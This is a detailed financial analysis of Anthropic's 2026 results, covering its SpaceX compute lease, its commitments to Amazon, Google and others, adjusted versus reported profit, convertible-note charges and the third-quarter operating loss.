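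Anthropic had firmly committed to much less than the headline figure of $45 billion. SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 added that neither side could give notice during the first three months (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Three months plus the 90-day notice period is about half a year, consistent with Musk's description of the deal as a 180-day lease. Six months at the full rate would cost $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

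Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX also relied on the exit clause when Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked whether it had considered filing the agreements publicly. It replied that its business did not substantially depend on the agreements, because either side could leave without penalty and other customers would readily take the chips.

The two companies later enlarged the deal. Anthropic said in its October prospectus that it could spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give 90 days' notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. If delivery is on time, Anthropic will owe about $12.4 billion for December through March.

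### Whether the reduced fee produced the profit

Analytics Drift objected in May that Anthropic's forecast profit coincided with a discount on its largest compute bill, and that the discount was unlikely to recur. Two months at the full SpaceX rate would have cost $2.5 billion, more than four times the forecast profit of $559 million. If the discount exceeded 22 percent, the full rate would have turned that profit into a loss.

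SpaceX has not published the reduced fee, but its accounts allow an estimate. An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 19.5 percent of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue. Fortune (2026) put that revenue at $7.8 billion, so Customer B accounted for about $1.5 billion.

Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic in October, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The identification concerned the third quarter and came from one anonymous source, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元* (杨, 2026). SpaceX probably used the label for the same customer in the second quarter.

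If so, Anthropic's bill was about $1 billion less than two months at the full rate would have cost. That difference is more than the forecast profit and close to the $974 million profit that Anthropic later reported.

But SpaceX was still bringing the capacity online, so the lower fee may have paid for fewer chips. The June prospectus described about 325,000 chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip per month at the full rate. At that price, $1.5 billion would rent just under 200,000 chips for two months. Colossus 1 alone had more than 220,000, according to Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic had access to about 200,000 chips on average over those two months, it paid about the same per chip as it would at the full rate.

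The table shows how the result changes with the number of chips, assuming SpaceX billed Anthropic $1.5 billion and Anthropic recorded the cost as it was billed.

| Average chips available in May and June | Cost at the full price per chip | Discount | Forecast profit without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $1.5 billion | about zero | about $560 million |
| 260,000 | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion | about $60 million |
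| 325,000 | $2.5 billion | $1.0 billion | loss of about $440 million |

The table also leaves revenue unchanged. Demand was strong that spring, so chips that Anthropic didn't yet have might have brought in more revenue than they cost.

#### Service or lease

If Anthropic treats the contract as an operating lease, it had to spread the rent evenly over the term, so most of any discount would not have shown up in its reported profit. The contract is arguably a lease, because Anthropic took the entire output of a named site. SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", which suggests a service, but accountants classify a contract by its terms rather than its title.

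The length of the lease would matter too. When both sides can leave without a significant penalty, the rules generally count only the period that binds them, here about six months. Payments for that period total $6.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for May and June combined and $1.25 billion for each of the next four months. If Anthropic spread that total evenly over the six months, it would have recorded about $2.2 billion in the second quarter. If it spread the cost through May 2029 instead, it would have recorded about $2.4 billion. Both figures assume that all the chips were available from the start, and would differ if some came later, since rent on those chips begins only when they arrive.

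The published accounts of Anthropic's filing don't make clear which treatment it used, and neither company has disclosed how many chips SpaceX delivered in May and June. The discount may therefore have added anywhere from nothing to about $1 billion to second-quarter profit.

Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, found the timing suspicious in June. But he argued that even if the discount explained half of the expected fall in compute cost per dollar of revenue, the other half came from fuller use of chips and cheaper inference, and would last. Based on the $1 billion estimate, the discount could account for up to 9 cents of the forecast 15-cent fall, slightly more than the half he allowed for.

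Rolfes called the third quarter, when the full rate would apply, the real test. It was a poor test because Anthropic also seems to have rented much more capacity. Customer B accounted for about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, while three months at the June rate would have cost $3.75 billion. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Anthropic also reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the quarter, though neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has connected the two figures.

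The objection is stronger as a point about timing. Anthropic had no SpaceX bill in April and only a partial one in May and June, and the bill then more than tripled. Even without any discount per chip, the second quarter was an unusually favourable time to measure profit.

### Amazon, Google and Broadcom

Anthropic's agreements with the big cloud companies are larger and take effect more slowly. In April 2026, it committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, including its Trainium chips, for up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026). The amended prospectus puts the minimum at $110.0 billion. Spread evenly, that would be $2.75 billion a quarter, about half of Anthropic's compute expense in the second quarter of 2026. But Amazon delivers the capacity in stages, so much of the cost comes later.

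Anthropic also agreed to buy at least five gigawatts of compute from Google, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026). The minimum it owes Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the prospectus and its amendment, Rijo reports. Sean puts the minimum for Microsoft at $44.9 billion. In total, Anthropic owes the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion if they deliver.

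Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on its TPU processors, supports Anthropic by guaranteeing debt used to buy TPUs. A separate company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent is meant to repay the lenders. Smalera describes the borrowing as about $6 billion and $25 billion of senior notes, which have first claim on repayment, and $4.5 billion of riskier notes. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. As Forkast explains, the senior lenders are therefore relying more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's.

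This arrangement lets Anthropic use the chips without spending some $35 billion up front to buy them. Smalera reported that the parties intended to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. The lease itself would probably still appear there, since US rules normally require a company to show a lease of more than a year as a liability once it begins.

Anthropic plans to do more of this through its Anthropic Direct programme, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Five years may be most of a chip's useful life, so some of the agreements could be finance leases. In that case, future operating profit would exclude the interest, which would make later periods look better when compared with the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic began signing the agreements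 around the end of September, too late to affect that quarter.

### $895.4 billion of commitments

In the amended prospectus, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The October version had left the total blank, which helps explain why earlier reports differed. Forlini reported up to $567 billion and Parekh $750 billion, while Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion.

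Anthropic doesn't owe all of this now, and some of it may never come due. The schedule below uses figures from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), with the later amounts found by subtraction.

| Period | Expected payments |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $378 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | about $448 billion |

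Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, by Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, almost twice the $69.8 billion due in the first year. He also reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so the company was not using up its reserves.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the compute payments due in the next twelve months. If compute expense equaled those payments, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue in that year to keep compute at the third quarter's 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The expense and the payments won't match exactly, because a company can pay before or after it records a cost. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year.

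#### Conditions and exits

About $213.8 billion of the total comes from contracts that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing or a building. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site. Anthropic warned that suppliers who can't borrow might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all.

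These conditions protect Anthropic from paying for chips it never gets, but they don't give it the compute it needs to serve customers. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional payments falls in the first twelve months. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX could give notice from January 2027, before much of the capacity meant to replace its chips is ready.

The $895.4 billion also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, so Anthropic's future bills could be larger than that figure as well as smaller.

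Kahn worries that demand could slow while the cloud bills stay fixed. Suppose Anthropic has $100 billion of revenue and $58 billion of committed compute. If revenue falls by a fifth and Anthropic can't cancel any of that compute, compute costs rise from 58 to 72.5 cents per dollar of revenue.

### Suppliers as shareholders

Some of Anthropic's largest suppliers also own part of it. Google had invested $13.3 billion by July 2026 and promised up to $30 billion more, according to Roytburg. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2025, added $5 billion in April and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones.

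Critics call this circular finance because Google invests in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on Google's cloud. Google's cloud sales rise, and its stake gains value when new investors pay more for Anthropic's shares. In the second quarter, Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded $99 billion of investment gains, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX, and a net profit of $112.1 billion. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, told Fortune that it was "interesting that they're able to control or influence the value" of their own asset.

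Amazon's arrangement is more directly circular. Amazon offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute, so it can lend Anthropic money while billing it for that compute. Forlini lists up to $77 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon together.

The main reply is that Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use Claude. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so Google and Amazon could have produced the forecast $10.9 billion only by buying Claude, not shares. Forlini notes that both companies and Microsoft are customers. But Anthropic's five largest customers supplied only about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so even if all three suppliers were among the five, at least about three quarters came from others.

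This defense is weaker for costs. A supplier that owns Anthropic shares might charge less for compute because it expects to gain from a higher valuation, and that would increase Anthropic's operating profit without adding revenue. The published figures don't show whether this happened. SpaceX, whose discount attracted most of the criticism, does not appear among Anthropic's investors in these accounts, although Google owned about 6 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025.

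The suppliers' investments are also small compared with Anthropic's bills. Google and Amazon had invested about $26 billion, or 11 percent of the minimum of $231.3 billion that Anthropic must pay them. If they invested everything they have promised, the share would rise to a third. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors. If its valuation fell, it would have more trouble raising money. At the same time, Google and Amazon would be recording losses on their stakes and would have less reason to invest more.

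## What the profit figure includes and leaves out

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.2 billion, a reported operating profit of $974 million and a net loss of $66.3 billion. Anthropic subtracts different costs from revenue to calculate each figure, so whether the quarter was profitable depends on which costs ought to count.

### What the $559 million counted

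The May reports noted that the $559 million profit figure accounted for training costs but not stock-based pay, the part of wages that Anthropic pays in shares. Analytics Drift advised readers to note that exclusion before calling the quarter a turning point.

Prospectuses are subject to stricter rules than private fundraising documents. A company that gives an adjusted profit in a prospectus must also give the nearest official measure and explain the difference.

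The prospectus settled most of the Journal's doubts about Anthropic's accounting methods. Sacra and Nolan both say that Anthropic's adjusted operating profit excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, and neither lists training costs as an exclusion. The May forecast also included training costs and excluded stock-based pay, so the $559 million was almost certainly an adjusted figure. None of the May reports mentions charitable contributions, which leaves a small doubt about whether the two definitions match exactly.

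Some later commentary nevertheless described adjusted profit as excluding training costs. The mistake probably comes from Anthropic's gross margin of more than 80 percent, which does exclude them. Dina reported that margin in the same September article as Anthropic's expected adjusted profit, so a hurried reader could apply the exclusion to both.

The training bill is also too large for adjusted profit to have excluded it. Compute for training and research cost Anthropic more than $3.2 billion in the second quarter, by the estimate in the section on compute. Without that cost, adjusted profit would have been at least $4.2 billion, or 36 percent of revenue, but Anthropic's adjusted profit was 19 percent. Even half the estimated cost would exceed the whole difference between adjusted and reported profit, which also includes stock-based pay.

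### From adjusted to reported profit

Nineteen percent of $11.555 billion is about $2.2 billion. Because Anthropic rounds its margin to a whole percent, the exact amount could be from $2.14 billion to $2.25 billion. The table shows the steps from second-quarter revenue to reported operating profit.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $1.00 |
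| Compute, including training | −$5.56 billion | 48 cents |
| Other operating costs in the adjusted figure | about −$3.8 billion | 33 cents |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **about $2.2 billion** | **19 cents** |
| Stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions | about −$1.2 billion | 11 cents |
| **Reported operating profit** | **$0.97 billion** | **8 cents** |

The $1.2 billion is adjusted profit minus reported profit. Published accounts of the filing don't split it between stock-based pay and charitable contributions, but the quarters before and after suggest that nearly all of it was stock-based pay.

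Tully gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026. The reported result for the same period was an operating loss of $693 million, as Rijo notes. Subtracting the second quarter from both gives the first:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | First half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating result | about −$0.6 billion | about $2.2 billion | $1.62 billion |
| Stock-based pay and charitable contributions | about −$1.1 billion | about −$1.2 billion | −$2.31 billion |
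| Reported operating result | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.69 billion |

In the third quarter, the same excluded costs came to about $3.1 billion, including a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, they were about $1.1 billion. The amount stayed between $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion for three quarters, which suggests payroll rather than donations, since donations would probably have varied more.

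Leaving out this cost makes less difference than it used to, because the cost stayed nearly level while revenue rose sharply. The excluded costs equaled 23 percent of revenue in the first quarter and 11 percent in the second.

Anthropic's financial statements for these months follow US accounting rules, which makes them much better evidence than the May forecast. But Rijo points out that they are unaudited, meaning auditors haven't yet examined them as they would a full year's accounts.

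### Whether stock-based pay should count

Suppose an engineer joins a company for $300,000 a year in cash and $800,000 in shares, which she earns over four years. The company records $200,000 of stock-based pay each year. She costs $500,000 a year in the reported figures and $300,000 in the adjusted ones.

Paying her partly in shares doesn't make her work cheaper. If the company offered only the $300,000, she would probably take another job. The company could instead sell $200,000 of new shares to an investor each year and give her the money. Its shareholders would be in the same position, since the company would still be issuing $200,000 of shares to pay her, but adjusted profit would be $200,000 lower. Adjusted profit therefore depends on how the company pays her, which makes it a poor guide to what her work costs.

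This objection applies especially to Anthropic. Its staff build the models, so leaving out part of their pay is a little like leaving out part of the cost of chips. The cost also recurs every quarter, and employees could treat their shares nearly as cash. Sacra reports that in February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion.

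Even the reported figure may understate what the staff received. US rules generally fix the cost of a share award at its value on the day the company grants it. If the share price triples, the engineer's $800,000 of shares becomes worth $2.4 million, but the company still records only $800,000. Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, so employees who joined before the rise earned far more than the company recorded as their pay.

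Some private companies also grant shares that employees receive only if the company lists on a stock exchange. The company records no expense for these shares until the listing, when it has to book the cost of several years' work at once. The published accounts don't show whether Anthropic has such awards. If it does, its second-quarter profit leaves out some pay that employees had already earned.

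One argument for using the adjusted figure is that the stock-based pay it excludes doesn't reduce the cash Anthropic has for bills such as rent and chips. The company could have paid employees $1.2 billion in shares during the quarter and still had its full $2.2 billion adjusted profit to spend, setting aside the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers.

The dilution of shareholders was also small. At the $900 billion valuation investors agreed to in May, $1.2 billion of shares is about 0.13 percent of Anthropic, or roughly half a percent over a year. The actual dilution may have been greater, because a dollar of expense from an award made in early 2025 represents many more shares than a dollar from a recent award.

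Adjusted profit can also make quarters easier to compare. A large charitable gift in one quarter has little to do with whether serving customers became cheaper, so it makes sense to look at an unusual donation separately. That reasoning doesn't justify removing a payroll cost that recurs every quarter. Reported operating profit is the better measure of whether customers paid enough to cover the cost of running Anthropic.

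#### What survives on the stricter measure

Anthropic's claim to a first profitable quarter holds on both the adjusted and the reported measure, each of which showed a loss in the first quarter and a profit in the second. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), which draws on a reading of all 421 pages of the prospectus, also describes the second quarter as the company's first operating profit. From the first quarter to the second, the adjusted result improved by about $2.8 billion and the reported one by $2.6 billion, so very little of the improvement came from leaving out pay.

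Anthropic was profitable over the first half of 2026 only if $2.3 billion of costs are left out. With those costs included, it lost $693 million.

The May forecast looks weaker too. If Anthropic expected the excluded costs to stay at the first quarter's $1.1 billion, an adjusted profit of $559 million meant a reported loss of about $500 million, so the company was probably not forecasting a profit under US accounting rules. The quarter was profitable under those rules only because Anthropic beat its forecast.

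The choice of measure also affects how expensive the shares look, but investors valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion would be relying on future growth with either one. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that, at that valuation, Anthropic would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to be priced like the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies. Multiplied by four, its second-quarter adjusted profit would be about $8.8 billion and its reported profit $3.9 billion. These are also operating profits, whereas Fortune's ratios use net income, which Anthropic didn't have.

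### How an operating profit becomes a net loss

Anthropic's operating profit was $974 million, but the headline of an earlier article by Rijo reported a net loss of $66.3 billion. The difference is about $67.3 billion of charges unrelated to serving customers or training models. Most of these charges probably came from convertible notes.

Companies often raise money through these notes when they can't yet agree on a share price with an investor. The value of Anthropic's notes rose with its share price, and the company had to book the increase as a loss.

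A hypothetical company has revenue of $100 million a year and operating costs of $90 million. An investor has lent it $50 million through a note that converts into 5 million shares, each worth $10. The share price rises to $30 in the first year and falls to $20 in the second. The example ignores interest and tax.

| | First year: shares rise from $10 to $30 | Second year: shares fall from $30 to $20 |
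|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $100 million |
| Operating costs | −$90 million | −$90 million |
| Operating profit | $10 million | $10 million |
| Value of the note at year-end | $150 million | $100 million |
| Gain or loss on the note | −$100 million | +$50 million |
| Net result | loss of $90 million | profit of $60 million |
| Cash from the business | $10 million | $10 million |

The company has the same sales and costs in both years, but its net result is much worse in the year when investors grow more confident in it than in the year when they lose confidence. When the investor converts the note, the company hands over 5 million shares and the debt disappears without any cash payment. After that, changes in the share price no longer affect the company's income.

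#### The first half of 2026

The published accounts separate the charges on financing instruments from other items only for the first half as a whole. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, puts the non-cash changes in fair value at $72.4 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026), a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, attributes them to bonds that could convert into Anthropic shares. Subtracting Sacra's third-quarter figures from its nine-month totals gives the same amount, to more decimal places:

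| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion |
| Changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments | $72.39 billion |
| Everything else, by subtraction | $7.67 billion |
| **Net loss** | **$80.75 billion** |

The charge is plausible given how much Anthropic's valuation rose. Investors valued the company at $380 billion including the new money in the February funding round, and at $900 billion before the new money in the May round. The value of a share therefore rose about 2.4-fold. If the notes and similar instruments rose by the same factor, an increase from about $53 billion to $125 billion would produce the $72.4 billion charge. This check is rough because Anthropic may have used other prices in its accounts.

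The timing of the rise in valuation also explains why the profitable quarter had the larger net loss. Most of the rise came between February and May, and Anthropic announced the higher price on May 28, during the second quarter. Subtracting the second quarter's net loss of $66.3 billion from the half-year total leaves a net loss of $14.4 billion for the first quarter.

Other AI companies show the same pattern. Cape Fear Advisors found roughly $40 billion of charges between OpenAI's operating loss and its net loss, and wrote that "The investor’s gain is the issuer’s charge." This is true of a note that the company carries at current value, but not of ordinary shares, because a company records no loss when its shares become more valuable.

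#### Whether the net loss matters

Most commentators dismissed the $80.7 billion loss as an accounting effect. In EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026), a PitchBook analyst separates the charges from the costs of running the business. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that the notes are "already de facto converted", so the company should not expect to repay them in cash.

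They are right that the charge is almost no help in judging whether Claude is profitable to sell, but it does reflect some cost to the other owners. In the invented example, the investor put in $50 million and ended the first year with a claim to $150 million of shares. The other owners gave up the extra $100 million, because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company. At Anthropic, the people who owned shares while the notes were gaining value bear this cost. Someone who buys shares later doesn't pay for it again, provided the price reflects all the shares the notes will become.

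Without the changes in fair value, Anthropic would still have had a first-half net loss of about $8.4 billion, equal to half its revenue. Only $693 million of that was an operating loss. The other $7.67 billion has to come from interest, tax or further financing charges, with no explanation in the published accounts.

Most of it was probably not cash, because Anthropic's operating cash flow was positive in the same period, and under US rules interest and tax payments reduce that figure. The fair-value charges explain about 90 percent of the net loss.

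### Cash flow

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. It spent $482 million of that on equipment and other long-lived assets, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Neither figure includes money from investors, such as the $65 billion funding round in May. The published accounts give no separate cash flow for the second quarter.

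Operating cash flow was $2.3 billion higher than even the adjusted profit for the same half-year. Stock-based pay can't explain the difference, because adjusted profit already excludes it. The difference must come from items such as interest received, or from cash received or paid at a different time from when the related revenue or expense was recorded.

A growing company can increase its cash flow by paying its bills later. If Anthropic always paid its compute suppliers a month late, its first-half payments would have included December's bill of about $1 billion but not June's of about $1.9 billion, assuming each month cost the average for its quarter. Its payments would have been about $0.9 billion lower than its expenses, raising its cash flow by that amount, but it would have to pay June's bill in July.

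Late payment by customers has the opposite effect. If every customer had also paid a month late, Anthropic would have collected about $0.7 billion for December instead of $3.9 billion for June, or $3.2 billion less. Since its cash flow was well above its profit, many customers probably paid promptly or in advance. Anthropic still has to provide any service paid for in advance, so some of the cash it received in the first half will bring costs later.

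Mowshowitz counts Anthropic as profitable partly because of this positive cash flow, but cash flow isn't profit, and Anthropic reported an operating loss for the same six months. His broader point, that the business wasn't relying on new investment to pay its bills in the first half, is better supported. If Anthropic had paid the $2.3 billion of stock-based pay and charitable contributions in cash, its operations would still have brought in about $1.6 billion more than they used.

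He also points out that Anthropic has used up little of its investors' money. By his count, it had used about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised and still had $131 billion. Sacra puts the amount raised at about $125 billion, which is less than Anthropic held, but the two counts may treat borrowing differently. On either count, the cash Anthropic has consumed since 2021 is a small fraction of the $80.7 billion net loss it reported for six months.

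## The forecast compared with the reported results

Anthropic beat its second-quarter forecast on revenue, compute cost and profit, then made an operating loss in the third quarter. The results came out in stages between August and November 2026.

### From the August figures to the prospectus

In August, Anthropic gave prospective investors a preliminary revenue figure of more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports that the company's documents also showed positive adjusted operating income, but gives no amount. It cautions that Anthropic could still revise the figures. An August article that gives the quarter's profit as $559 million probably repeats the May forecast as if it were the result.

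The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* treated the profit as the more important news, because the leading AI labs had not been able to report one before. It also pointed out that four quarters at $11.5 billion would total $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run-rate from May. This makes sense if Anthropic measured the run-rate just before announcing it on May 28, because the 28 days of sales behind it would then fall around the middle of the quarter.

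The public prospectus of October 26 replaced the preliminary figure with revenue of $11.555 billion and an operating profit of $974 million. The profit was easy to miss because, as Rijo explains, the main financial statements covered January to June together and showed an operating loss of $693 million. Only the quarterly tables showed the two quarters separately.

Anthropic's November 2 amendment added third-quarter results. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of that filing, also gives the exact second-quarter adjusted profit, $2.235 billion.

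### The second quarter against the forecast

| Second quarter of 2026 | May forecast | Reported result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.9 billion | $11.555 billion | 6% higher |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 56 cents | 48 cents | 8 cents lower |
| Compute expense | about $6.1 billion | about $5.6 billion | about $0.5 billion lower |
| Adjusted operating profit | $559 million | $2.235 billion | four times as high |
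| Reported operating profit | not given | $974 million | |

The $559 million forecast excluded stock-based pay, so the comparable result is the adjusted profit of $2.235 billion. Comparing the forecast with the reported profit of $974 million makes it look much more accurate than it was, because the reported profit is net of about $1.3 billion in costs that the adjusted figure excludes.

Profit beat the forecast by about $1.68 billion. Extra revenue accounted for about $0.66 billion of this, lower compute spending for $0.54 billion, and lower spending on everything else for $0.48 billion. These amounts are approximate because the forecast compute expense is calculated from a rounded share of a rounded revenue figure.

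Higher revenue explains only about two fifths of the difference. If Anthropic had spent $6.1 billion on compute, as its forecast implied, the higher revenue would have lowered compute costs to 53 cents per dollar of revenue. The other five cents of the difference came from spending less on compute than planned.

Surprisingly, Anthropic sold more and used less compute than it expected. Suppliers may have delivered some capacity late, which would only have delayed some of the spending until the next quarter. Alternatively, Anthropic may have trained less or put a generous allowance for costs in the forecast. The published accounts don't include the reason.

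### The third quarter

Revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion that Anthropic reported to investors on October 14, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets larger, but the dollar increase shrank too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, or by about a fifth.

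Total operating costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. They grew by $1.5 billion more than revenue, which turned the $974 million operating profit into an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the loss as $536 million, but Rijo, Nolan and Caijing give $567 million.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Effect on profit |
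|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion | +$5.40 billion |
| Compute | −$5.56 billion | −$9.86 billion | −$4.30 billion |
| Other costs in the adjusted figure | −$3.76 billion | −$4.63 billion | −$0.87 billion |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **$2.24 billion** | **$2.46 billion** | **+$0.23 billion** |
| Donation-matching charge | not given separately | −$1.96 billion | −$1.96 billion |
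| Stock-based pay and any other charitable contributions | −$1.26 billion | −$1.07 billion | +$0.19 billion |
| **Reported operating result** | **$0.97 billion** | **−$0.57 billion** | **−$1.54 billion** |

Some columns differ from their totals by $0.01 billion because of rounding. The donation row assumes that Anthropic had no such charge in the second quarter.

Adjusted profit rose by 10 percent while revenue rose by 47 percent, so the adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.

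In the amendment, Anthropic attributed the operating loss "primarily" to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Together these costs are more than twelve times the loss, but subtracting them doesn't give a realistic estimate of the quarter's result without them, because Anthropic needed compute to serve its customers, whatever the type of contract.

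#### Why short-term compute costs more

Anthropic wrote that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Deutscher explains that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Demand in the third quarter was higher than expected, so Anthropic had to buy more at short notice.

A supplier with a five-year contract can borrow against it and knows the chips will earn money throughout. With a six-month contract, it has to allow for the time the chips might sit idle before the next customer arrives. If it expects to rent them out only 80 percent of the time, it has to charge 25 percent more to earn the same amount. When chips are scarce, it can charge even more, because a buyer who needs them this month has few alternatives.

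Anthropic describes the $5 billion as the full price of the compute, including what the same capacity would have cost under a longer contract. Deutscher calls it a charge, which could suggest a one-time penalty. Only the premium over the longer-contract price was avoidable, and Anthropic did not disclose it. The table shows what the third-quarter result would have been without the premium, for three possible sizes.

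| Premium over the multi-year price | Extra cost within the $5.0 billion | Operating result without the premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about $0.45 billion | loss of about $0.1 billion |
| 25% | $1.0 billion | profit of about $0.4 billion |
| 50% | about $1.7 billion | profit of about $1.1 billion |

Anthropic would have broken even at a premium of about 13 percent. "Significantly more" probably means more than 13 percent, in which case the quarter would have been profitable at multi-year prices, even with the donation charge.

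Nolan attributes the lower adjusted margin largely to short-term compute. A premium of about 20 percent could explain the whole fall, but price cuts also contributed. Adding back the $600 million that Anthropic estimated it lost to the cuts would raise the third quarter's adjusted margin from 14.5 to 17.4 percent, assuming customers would have used Claude just as much at the old prices.

The premium may also be a delayed cost of the second quarter's success. Anthropic spent less on compute than planned that spring, while demand was growing quickly, and then paid more for extra capacity in the summer. This explanation is consistent with both quarters' results, but the filings don't establish the connection.

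Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open. Capacity usually takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, so anything ordered in October 2026 would arrive between October 2027 and April 2028, although some earlier orders will arrive sooner.

Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic's compute data implied a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 percent, which matches the forecast of 56 cents in compute costs per dollar of revenue. It estimated that the $965 billion valuation required a margin of 40 to 50 percent and annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. It also estimated that the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less if its margin were below 35 percent.

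The same subtraction gives a margin of 52 percent for the actual second quarter and 42 percent for the third. Anthropic's margin fell from just above PitchBook's range to near the bottom of it in three months. Unlike an ordinary gross margin, these figures also subtract training compute.

#### The donation-matching charge

In a donation-matching programme, an employer adds to what its employees give to charity. Anthropic's charge used no cash, so the company probably gave or promised shares. For example, if an employee donates 1,000 shares worth $80 each and the company matches them one for one, it records an $80,000 expense but spends no cash. The published accounts don't include the actual terms of Anthropic's programme.

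Without the $1.96 billion charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.39 billion in the third quarter:

**−$0.567 billion + $1.96 billion = $1.393 billion**

That is 43 percent more than the second quarter's operating profit, and 8.2 percent of revenue, compared with 8.4 percent in the second quarter. Anthropic's operating margin was nearly unchanged, even though it spent ten cents more on compute per dollar of revenue, because its other costs, including stock-based pay, had grown much more slowly than revenue.

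Nolan writes that a surge in computing costs pushed Anthropic back into an operating loss. Compute did take a larger share of revenue. If it had stayed at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion, despite the donation charge. But revenue rose by $5.4 billion while compute spending rose by $4.3 billion, so even with the extra compute, Anthropic would have made a profit without the donation charge.

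Leaving out the charge makes the two quarters easier to compare, but there will be less reason to leave it out if similar charges appear regularly.

#### The net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about a third of the second quarter's. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, including agreements that give investors shares later in return for money now.

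The company also reported an adjusted net profit of $3.167 billion, according to Caijing. That is about $700 million more than its adjusted operating profit. Interest on its large cash reserves could explain the difference. On September 30, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

### What Anthropic had told investors to expect

In May, Anthropic warned that it might not stay profitable for the full year because it planned to spend more on compute. The third-quarter loss fits that warning, and compute was one of the two causes. The May reports did not forecast the donation charge.

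Whether the warning came true depends on the measure. For the first nine months of the year, Anthropic had a reported operating loss of $1.26 billion and an adjusted operating profit of about $4.1 billion. The May forecast used an adjusted figure, and if the warning did too, Anthropic did better than it had feared. Engadget's stronger version, that Anthropic expected no profit in the following quarters, was correct for the third quarter on the reported measure but not on the adjusted one.

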